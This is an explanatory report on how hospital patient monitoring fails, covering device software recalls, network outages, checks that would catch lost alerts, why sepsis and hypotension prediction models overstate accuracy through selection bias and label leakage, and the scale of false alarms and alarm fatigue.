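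The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two deaths related to the fault. As with the glucose sensors, these reports do not prove that the fault caused the harm. The count could also be too low, because a doctor could report a case only after linking a stroke or collapse to a notification that never arrived.

The number of people affected is also unclear. The recall record lists a quantity of about 130,000 and 41,282 customers. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* interprets the 130,000 as sensor patches. But the recalled product is software, and Philips offered to reprocess patients' prescriptions, so the figure may count prescriptions instead. Either way, it is not the number of missed events. The record also lists one copy of the software in use, so a single setting could affect doctors across the United States. The recall covers versions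 6.5 to 7.4, which suggests that the setting stayed in place through several upgrades.

The FDA gives the cause as "use error", while Philips (2025) calls the fault a software configuration issue. The two descriptions are compatible. Since there was only one copy of the software, the "user" was probably someone working for Philips or its subsidiary Braemar, which made the software, rather than a doctor or patient. The FDA can revise its finding until the recall ends, and the recall was still open in April 2026.

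Philips also says it found the problem proactively, by acting quickly on signals from its monitoring of products already in use. It does not say what those signals were, or why the fault continued for two years before they led the company to find it. Philips wrote to customers on December 18, 2024, about five months after the last affected events. MedTech Dive, citing the FDA's database, reported that the recall began on November 20, but the database now gives December 18.

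The remedy left much of the work to doctors. Each practice had to log on to a website, acknowledge the letter, look through a list of its affected patients and choose whose recordings, if any, Philips should reprocess. Philips then posted either a report of what had changed or a note that nothing had. If reprocessing turned up an urgent event, the practice did not get the usual urgent notification and had to find the event in the report. Philips did not contact patients, because the FDA notice made that the doctors' responsibility, so a patient whose doctor had retired or ignored the letter might never learn of the problem.

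### Updates, lost connections and silenced alarms

Hospital systems fail in similar ways. On October 28, 2025, Philips released an update to its Patient Information Center iX, the central station that collects readings from its monitors. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Patient Information Center iX* (2026) reports that the update changed the filters that determine which events are sent to staff phones, without notifying users. A nurse who relied on her phone for certain alerts could suddenly have stopped getting them. Health Canada's *Patient Information Center IX* reports that the company found the problem internally in November. Letters asking hospitals to check their filters went out around December 22, eight weeks after the release. The recall covers 146 units.

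According to the FDA, Philips warned in November 2023 that notifications to Apple devices might fail to send under certain conditions. The company told hospitals to watch patients at the central station or the bedside instead.

Other faults occur between the patient and the central station. Patients on telemetry are encouraged to walk, and as they do, their transmitters switch from one wireless access point to the next. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Smarthopping 2.0 AP 1.4 GHz* (2026) covers 13,470 units. The MX40, a wearable monitor, could not reconnect to the central station when it moved between two types of access point and the signal strength changed quickly. A hospital that had replaced only some of its access points would have had both types. An earlier recall of the same equipment, in November 2024, included an access point that reset itself after 82.85 days, when an internal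 counter reached its limit. A month-long test would not have found that fault, and the FDA warned that patient data could be lost.

In June 2026 Philips wrote to hospitals about a newer device, the Telemetry Monitor 5500, which can reset to its factory state, lose its settings and label, and then fail to reconnect. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Telemetry Monitor 5500 1.4 GHz* (2026) lists 909 units in ten states. Until new software arrives, staff are to keep using the monitor but avoid touching its screen while it starts up. That is a lot to ask of a busy nurse, and an agency nurse may never have seen the letter. Neither reconnection record states whether the central station sounds an alarm when a device drops out. With an alarm, the fault is a nuisance that staff can respond to, but without one the patient is left unmonitored.

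Alarms can also be silent because someone turned them off. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelliVue Patient Monitor MX750* (2025) says only that IntelliVue bedside monitors "did not alarm" and again gives the cause as use error. It lists 1,913,441 units, which may cover every model in the recall. Health Canada's *Philips IntelliVue Patient Monitors* explains that users can switch all alarms off indefinitely. This makes sense in an operating theatre or during a resuscitation, where staff are already watching the patient. In the cases that led to complaints, the alarms had stayed off and staff may not have known. Some complaints reported severe harm or death.

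Philips asked hospitals to review how they had configured their monitors. It also plans to make users of one model, the MP5, complete an extra confirmation step before switching the alarms off indefinitely. That helps if someone presses the wrong button, but not if a nurse takes over the patient an hour later without knowing the alarms are off. The monitors also offer a timed pause, after which the alarms come back on automatically.

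The scale of the problem is hard to judge, partly because faults that nobody noticed are never reported. The FDA's *TPLC*, a database covering products over their whole life, holds about 14,000 reports on patient monitors with alarms from 2021 to early 2026. The phrase "No Audible Alarm" appears in 2,304 of them, and 881 mention a communication or transmission problem. The number of reports per year rose from 1,470 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025. Some reports will involve broken speakers or misunderstandings, and more reporting may explain part of the rise. Philips accounts for 15 of the 43 recalls listed in the database, which is partly why so many examples here involve its products, but it also sells a great many monitors.

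### When a server or a whole network goes down

In *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (2026), Jabin analysed an incident in a heart intensive care unit. The central monitoring system lost its connection to the server twice in one day, around 11:00 and 13:00. While disconnected, it neither displayed nor stored patient data. Staff received no alert and discovered the problem at 16:00, when they tried to look back at the recordings. A specially trained colleague followed the restart instructions, but the command did nothing and the screen froze, so the IT department had to restart the main computer.

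The unit found no confirmed harm, but it had lost the record that would have shown any. Intensive-care nurses are close to their patients, so the same gap on an ordinary ward might have been more dangerous. Jabin classified the incident under five safety frameworks and, under all five, found causes in the system's design and organisation and no unsafe act by frontline staff. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one person applied all five frameworks to the same short incident report. But the basic finding, that staff followed instructions that did not work, hardly depends on the frameworks.

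Wider outages are easier to notice. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The American Hospital Association stressed in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) that it was not an attack. At least 759 US hospitals had disruptions, which affected 1,098 separate services, 239 of them patient-facing, according to research published in *JAMA Network Open* and reported in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Some hospitals lost fetal monitors and cardiac telemetry, according to Digital Health Insights. These figures don't show how many monitored patients were affected or for how long. When screens fail across a whole building, staff at least know that they have to check patients by hand, but every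 ward needs extra nurses at once.

Much less is known about monitoring lost through security failures. The website beudamed, which compiles FDA recalls, lists an April 2025 recall of a patient monitor with nine known security weaknesses. A group of entries from October 2025 followed an FDA letter about possible security problems in one company's devices. None of these entries reports that an intruder interrupted a patient's monitoring. Makers usually fix such weaknesses with software updates, but updates can also cause failures. One update caused the CrowdStrike outage, and another changed the phone filters.

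### Which defences would have caught the Philips fault?

The simplest defence is a heartbeat message, a short signal that a device sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still connected. The receiver runs a timer and raises a technical alert when the messages stop. If a transmitter sends a message every ten seconds and the receiver raises the alert after three are missed, staff learn of a lost connection within about half a minute. The timer must run on a machine that keeps working during the fault. In the heart unit, a timer on the central display could have raised the alert at 11:00, but one on the server might have had no way to reach the staff. Heartbeat messages would not have revealed the Philips fault, because the sensors stayed connected and the application kept running.

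A system that detects a lost connection also needs to alert staff. GE HealthCare's central station displayed "NO COMM", so some part of the system had detected the loss. A "no data" alarm turns such a gap into a sound or a message. It needs a short delay, because wearables often lose readings and staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off for every gap. It also needs testing. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelliVue Patient Monitor MX400* (2025) concerns monitors whose "No Device Data" alarm could fail after someone disconnected a ventilator. A technician can check for this by pulling out the cable and listening for the alarm. That check would not have caught the problem with Philips's telemetry software, because data never stopped arriving.

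An end-to-end test event checks the whole route. An engineer creates a fictitious patient, feeds in a recorded ECG that contains a known abnormal rhythm, and times how long the event takes to reach the technician's screen and the doctor's phone. If the event does not arrive, the system alerts someone by another route. Such a test could have caught the Philips fault within a day, but only with the right recording. Most events may still have been getting through, so a test that used a single textbook case of atrial fibrillation could have passed every morning for two years. The test set needs an example for each branch of the software, including the difficult recordings that go to a second analysis. Hospitals would also need to test message delivery to each type of phone and for each type of event.

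Counting is less dependent on guessing the right test. Every event that the software receives should end up in one of three places:

events received = events reviewed + events rejected for a stated reason + events waiting

Anything left over is lost. These invented figures compare a day when the second analysis works with a day when it is off.

| Events | Step on | Step off |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
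| Reviewed by a technician | 620 | 500 |
| Rejected as artefact | 370 | 370 |
| Waiting | 10 | 10 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 120 |

This check would probably have exposed the Philips fault on its first day. The check does not work if the software counts every event it does not route as "rejected", because the totals then balance.

Comparing counts over time can reveal a fault that loses only some episodes. Suppose a service normally passes on 40 episodes of ventricular tachycardia a day and a fault cuts this to 28. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, about 6 here, so a drop of 12 on one day could be chance. Over a week the count falls from 280 to 196, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a drop of 84 when random variation is about 17. Real counts vary more than this because one patient can produce dozens of episodes, but counting patients with at least one episode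 reduces the problem. The method also needs a period when the system worked, so it cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start.

Change control is meant to prevent the fault in the first place. Before anyone alters software or settings, a second person approves the change. Afterwards, a program compares every setting with the old list and reports the differences. If someone switched off Secondary Analysis in 2022, a comparison that included that setting would have shown it the same day, and hospitals could have found their altered phone filters the same way. Old software needs the same control as new. In 2025 Philips recalled a USB drive because its outdated software could bring back a fault the company had already corrected, and the FDA gave the cause as "software change control". Hospitals can also install an update on one ward first and wait a few days, which limits the damage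 if the other checks miss a fault.

Downtime procedures begin once someone knows that monitoring has stopped. GE HealthCare tells hospitals to move patients to bedside monitors, call their own engineers and the company, and confirm afterwards that monitoring has returned. A ward without spare monitors has to return to checking patients by hand, which is slow, so its plan should list the patients to see first. Jabin recommends testing restart instructions in advance and providing a backup that keeps recording when the server is down. After the repair, someone has to use those recordings to look for what the system missed. Philips could offer to reprocess its patients' ECGs because it still had them, but the heart unit had no recordings of its gaps.

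## Why do models do worse on the ward than in testing?

A model can be wrong far more often than its published tests suggested, even when it receives every reading on time and runs without a fault. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* that models for early sepsis and lung failure generally score from about 0.80 to over 0.90 on the usual measure of accuracy, but do worse at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

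That measure is the area under the curve (AUC). Researchers pair every patient who had the event with every patient who did not, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the patient who had the event. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

### A blood pressure model that may have learned a cutoff

Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to warn anaesthetists before a patient's blood pressure falls. A catheter in an artery records the pressure wave during surgery. The software combines 23 features of the wave into a score from 0 to 100, and an alarm sounds at 85. The developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute, and reported an AUC of 0.95 for predicting it five minutes ahead.

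In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) thought the index's results looked too good. The published curve implied that, at some threshold, the index caught more than 60% of upcoming hypotensive episodes with almost no false alarms. An accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, called such accuracy unlikely because blood loss, surgical handling and anaesthetic drugs can all lower a patient's blood pressure.

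Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the problem to how the developers chose their cases. For a positive case, the developers took a reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. For a negative case, they took the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 throughout. These invented patients show what that rule does:

| Patient | Pressure now | What happens next | Place in the data |
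|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | Falls to 62 | Positive case |
| B | 72 | Stays between 68 and 74 | Left out |
| C | 88 | Stays above 80 | Negative case |
| D | 84 | Falls to 60 | Positive case |

The developers' data leave out patients like B, who cause false alarms. Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 72 and 30 of them go on to become hypotensive. The developers' rule keeps those 30 and drops the other 70. A model that warns whenever the pressure is below 75 is then right 30 times out of 30 in testing, but 30 times out of 100 in the operating theatre. Because warning below 75 is never wrong in the developers' data, the model can't improve its accuracy there by learning from other features of the wave.

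The formula is a trade secret, so Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not check it directly. Instead they simulated pressures that predicted hypotension only modestly well, deleted the non-events below 75, and got a curve with the same lopsided shape and a much higher AUC. They also cited a 2019 study by Ranucci and colleagues, who sampled non-events in a way that avoided the bias and found an AUC of 0.77, though from only 77 episodes. Most of the other validation studies seem to share the problem. Three chose their cases as the developers had, including *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms*, which again took non-events only from stretches above 75. Three more had similarly lopsided curves and did not specify how they chose their non-events. Two analyses started from the index's alarms and looked for hypotension in the next 20 minutes, but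 neither compared the index with the current pressure.

Edwards' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* brochure says the index predicts better than mean arterial pressure. Davies and colleagues, including Vistisen himself, found some support for this in 2020, with an AUC of 0.93 for the index and 0.81 for pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen reply that only the index's curve had the suspicious shape, and that the paper does not describe its case selection well enough to explain why. The original developers also argued that leaving out patients like B matters little, since a warning may help someone whose pressure is drifting between 65 and 75. That may be true, but it is a reason to treat slightly low pressure, which any monitor can detect.

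In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) made a more practical comparison. They took recordings from 91 Dutch surgical patients, whose anaesthetists had not seen the index, and worked out when each kind of alert would have sounded.

| Alert | Average warning | Alerts followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
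|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more, immediate | 2.4 min | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72, immediate | 2.2 min | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75, immediate | 3.5 min | 20% | 3.0% |

In the first row, the index's pop-up warning was correct about twice as often as a plain pressure alarm. But most of that advantage came from the 40-second delay, and the differences largely disappeared when Rellum and colleagues gave the pressure alarm the same delay. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the current pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99. If the two rank moments in almost the same order, nearly every index threshold has a matching pressure threshold.

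Trials of the index are inconclusive. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, those whose anaesthetists followed the index had less hypotension but more high blood pressure. Two other early trials also found less hypotension, but the largest of the four, with 214 patients, found no difference. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* notes that anaesthetists in that trial often did not act on the alerts, partly because the warnings were so short. The positive trials compared the index with usual care. A fairer test would give the comparison group a pressure alarm set at about 72 with a 40-second delay, which costs almost nothing.

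### Scores that depend on what doctors already suspect

A model can also do well in testing by detecting that staff have already acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the model's inputs. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's file, not raw sensor streams. In the first version, these entries included antibiotics.

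Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 14:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 14:15 the model processes the order and its score rises from 4 to 9, past the alert threshold of 6. At 15:00 a blood test shows failing kidneys, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation counts this as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had already ordered treatment before the score rose.

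Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it sent alerts for 18% of stays. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

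*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the leakage by evaluating the same model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
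| Before staff first ordered a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Performance in the last row is no better than chance. That row matters most because in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had acted before the patient met the definition.

Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop. Any model has less data early in a stay, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that predicting earlier caused about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop and leakage caused the rest, though the two models differ in other ways. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model.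 The model could rely on leakage and still improve outcomes, since a reminder may speed up a slow team even if it contains no new information.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version performed better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test often used to look for sepsis), the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

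Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from Massachusetts in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model. It did not fall when they ended the evaluation at the first cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they ended it at the first lactate order. Precision rose with this last cutoff, so the cutoff may have changed the mix of patients as well as removing leaked information.

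No evaluation of this kind can show whether the model finds sepsis that doctors miss completely. Sepsis-3, the definition both teams used, requires someone to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If nobody suspects sepsis and the patient is never treated, a correct alert counts as a false one.

### New patients, new devices and changed habits

Even a model with clean training data can fail when conditions change and the data it receives in use differ from the data it was built on. This is called distribution shift, and the COVID-19 pandemic caused it abruptly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first Epic model. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after them, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients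 with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of this rise can be explained without any fault in the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of their healthier patients were gone. If that had been the only change, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%. The rest of the rise came from sicker patients, from the model misreading a new disease, or both. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot separate these causes. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

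Ordinary differences between patients matter as well. The University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Each had retrained the model on its own patients, so a score of 30 did not mean the same thing in both places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar problem within one Boston hospital group. At a single threshold, the model wrongly flagged under 1% of sepsis-free patients younger than 34, but 32% of those over 69.

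A change of equipment is harder to notice. Aziz and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recognise the sensor or the care setting instead of the disease. Suppose the sickest patients in the training data all wore one brand of probe. The model could associate that probe's signal with danger, and if the hospital later bought that brand for every bed, every patient's risk score would rise.

Small offsets can also make a model underestimate risk. If a hospital trained its model on bedside monitors and then switched to van den Berge and colleagues' ear sensor, which reads slightly high, a patient whose monitor would have shown 90% might appear at about 92%. A firmware update that lengthened the averaging window could also flatten short dips that the model relied on. A hospital can check for both problems by running the old and new equipment on the same patients for a few days and comparing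 the model's scores.

Clinical practice also changes. Kamran and colleagues point out that US quality rules encourage hospitals to treat possible sepsis early. If doctors respond by ordering lactate for more patients, a lactate order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis, and a model that relies on such orders will send more false alerts. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy, but their study lasted less than six months and included no upheaval like that of 2020.

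### How good care can make a model look worse

A successful alert can remove the evidence that it was right. If a nurse responds to a warning and prevents the deterioration, the record shows an alert with no event after it. These invented figures assume that the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and misses another 10:

| | Nobody responds | Staff prevent half of the flagged events |
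|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 40 | 20 |
| Missed events | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is the same in both columns. If the developer retrains it on records from the second column, it will learn that patients with these warning signs often do well, and may give the next such patient a lower score.

Researchers try to correct for this, with mixed success. Rellum and colleagues excluded alerts that were followed by a rise in blood pressure of at least 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in two minutes, because a rise that fast usually means someone gave a drug. But the rule could also exclude false alarms in which the pressure recovered without treatment, and it could miss a slow response to fluids.

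Sepsis alerts can have the opposite effect by making their own predictions come true. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model was introduced, and the old model had already been sending alerts.

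The cleanest solution is to run the model silently, calculating scores that staff cannot see. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. both did this. Doctors still prevent some events by treating patients on their own initiative, but the alerts cannot influence the results. Once a hospital has switched the alerts on, it can get the same kind of evidence only by withholding some of them, which is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts work.

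### What a high AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the AUC would not change, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 20% risk. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted risks match how often the event occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

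Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk, although the scale runs from 0 to 100 like a percentage. When they treated the score as a probability, it differed from the observed rate by an average of 5 percentage points, in a population where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. The alerts can still be useful, because a hospital can choose a threshold from its own data, but the score will mislead a doctor who reads it as a probability.

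Easy comparisons can also raise an AUC. About two-thirds of the visits in the same study were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients who were admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.89, and the lower figure is more relevant to a ward nurse.

Tuttle and colleagues show that a model's measured performance depends heavily on which scores researchers count. The usual method takes one score per hospital stay, often the highest. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they tested the model every hour against whether sepsis began in the next eight, the average AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right, partly because sepsis is rare in any given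 eight hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

The model may score higher than 0.62 at other hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues used the version that had not been retrained locally, and they compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, so pooling all hours gives a model some credit just for scoring new arrivals higher. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version over the same eight-hour horizon and found an AUC of 0.84.

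AUC does not measure how early a warning comes. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* reports an AUC of 0.95 for the Hypotension Prediction Index in 41 intensive-care patients with COVID-19, but at the best threshold the median warning came less than four minutes before hypotension. That may be enough for a doctor at the bedside with a drug ready, but it would be of little use on a ward.

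Sepsis warnings come earlier, but researchers time them against a definition that patients may not meet until after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning at Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals came two hours before that point, so a typical correct alert might arrive about five hours after these clinicians would have begun treatment. The comparison is rough, because sepsis is easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward.

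### Do foundation models for body signals help?

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by starting with much more data. A foundation model learns general patterns from large amounts of mostly unlabelled data, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. Wang, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified AI Approach for Continuous Monitoring of Human Health and Diseases*, describe one trained on about 2.6 million hours of optical pulse signals from 25,000 adult intensive-care patients. They adapted it to estimate heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure and to detect atrial fibrillation, and report results as good as any published. They also propose a broader system, UNIPHY+, that would monitor patients from intensive care to home.

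This approach could reduce some kinds of leakage. A pulse wave contains no antibiotic orders, so a model that reads only the wave cannot directly copy a doctor's suspicion, although drugs that change the circulation do affect the wave. But Wang and colleagues want to add treatments and organ function from hospital records during training to help interpret the signal, which could bring the leakage back. Pretraining also doesn't solve the selection problem in the Hypotension Prediction Index. Someone still has to choose which moments count as events and non-events when adapting a foundation model to predict an event, and could leave out patient B again.

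The claim that this model is more resistant to distribution shift is plausible but unproven. A model trained on many kinds of patients and sensors should work better on new ones, but all of this model's data came from one institution. The patients were in intensive care, where people lie still and staff quickly replace loose probes, so the model has learned little about walking patients with wrist sensors. Wang and colleagues say the next step is to collect data from more hospitals. They also propose continually updating the model for each patient, which might help it follow that patient's normal readings but might also train it to treat a slow decline as normal.

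Wang and colleagues report an early result for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital, with an AUC of 0.82. Precision, averaged across all thresholds, was about 12% in a group where 5% of cases involved an arrest, so the model did better than guessing, but most of its warnings would still be false. They call the result promising but do not report a test at a second hospital.

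## Why are so many alarms false, and what do they do to staff?

High rates of false alerts, like the cardiac-arrest model's, are common in patient monitoring. Serious deterioration is rare and software checks for it many times a day, so even a small error rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event. Multiplying it by the sensitivity gives the share of all patients who set off a true alert. The share who set off a false one is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Together they give the positive predictive value (PPV):

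PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of patients deteriorate. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 deteriorate and 90 of them set off an alert, but so do 495 of the 9,900 who stay well. The PPV is therefore 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%. Catching all 100 would only raise it to 17%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would lift it to 48%, because nearly all the patients are well and false alerts would fall from 495 to 99.

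This calculation counts only one score per patient. A model that scores a patient every five minutes produces 288 scores a day. If each score has a specificity of 99%, a patient who stays stable all day sets off 288 × 0.01, or about 2.9, false alerts. A ward with 30 such patients gets about 86 a day, or one every 17 minutes.

The figure of 86 holds if every bed has a stable patient, no readings are missing, and every score above the threshold sends a new alert. The total is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how the alerts are spread among patients. If errors were independent, about 94% of patients would have at least one false alert a day. Real scores taken five minutes apart share most of their data, so a few patients would probably set off dozens of false alerts while others set off none. Muting repeats therefore helps a good deal. Without muting,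 keeping false alerts to 10 per 100 patient-days, the top of the range Jang and colleagues thought a ward could handle, would require a specificity of about 99.97% per score.

### How many alarms do monitors produce?

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded from 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day.

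Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm disturbances, using all seven available ECG leads, and found that 88.8% were false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient set off 5,725 of the alarms because most of the leads picked up the heartbeat too weakly for the software to count it. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were false too.

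Alarm settings also mattered. Another patient had persistent atrial fibrillation and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the limit or silenced the rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Those monitors are now more than a decade old. Later alarm counts are still very large, though they are hard to compare with the earlier ones because each team counted different things. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, cite a 2016 intensive-care study that found 45.5 alarms per patient per hour, with a positive predictive value of 36% for all devices and 7.6% for infusion pumps. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87%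 of which ended within 30 seconds.

Emergency departments have the same problem, with fewer staff per bed. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals in October and November 2023. About 340,000 were technical, most often reporting a faulty signal from a probe or electrode. The two larger departments each averaged an alarm every 30 seconds, or 17 to 18 per nurse per hour.

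### False alarms and useless ones

Papers on alarm fatigue often repeat that 72% to 99% of alarms are false, but they differ on which alarms this includes. *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (2023) gives that range for "false-positive alarms", whereas Azamfirei and colleagues give it for alarms that are either false or clinically irrelevant. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives a similar range, 85% to 99%, for "false or clinically insignificant" alarms, and *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86% to 99.5% for false alarms alone. Later authors usually credit the 72–99% range to a 2013 review by Sendelbach and Funk.

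The same alarms can yield very different percentages, depending on what an author counts. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an old study by Lawless in which the staff of a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms in a week. They classed 68% as false and 26% as set off by their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment. An author could correctly report either that 68% of these alarms were false or that 94% did not matter. By contrast, *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a study with more than 900 alarms per patient per day in which 71% were valid and only 15% were false.

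A valid alarm may still not be actionable. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* gives a lower figure, 5% to 13%, for alarms that lead to a response or intervention. But this lower figure depends on what staff did, so alarm fatigue could itself reduce it by making nurses ignore alarms that deserved a response.

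In the San Francisco data, 502 of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode without help. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated or whose doctors had ruled it out. By the 30-second standard, and excluding the 334 alarms from one patient, a nurse who ignored every alarm would have been right almost 300 times for each time she was wrong. The danger is that staff learn to ignore the alarms.

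Better signal analysis can remove false alarms, but it would leave most of the useless ones. Monitors in the San Francisco units produced 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a moderately fast beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. About 95% were false, and the guidelines call for no treatment even when the rhythm is real. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning. Restoring the default would have silenced all 4,361 alarms without new software.

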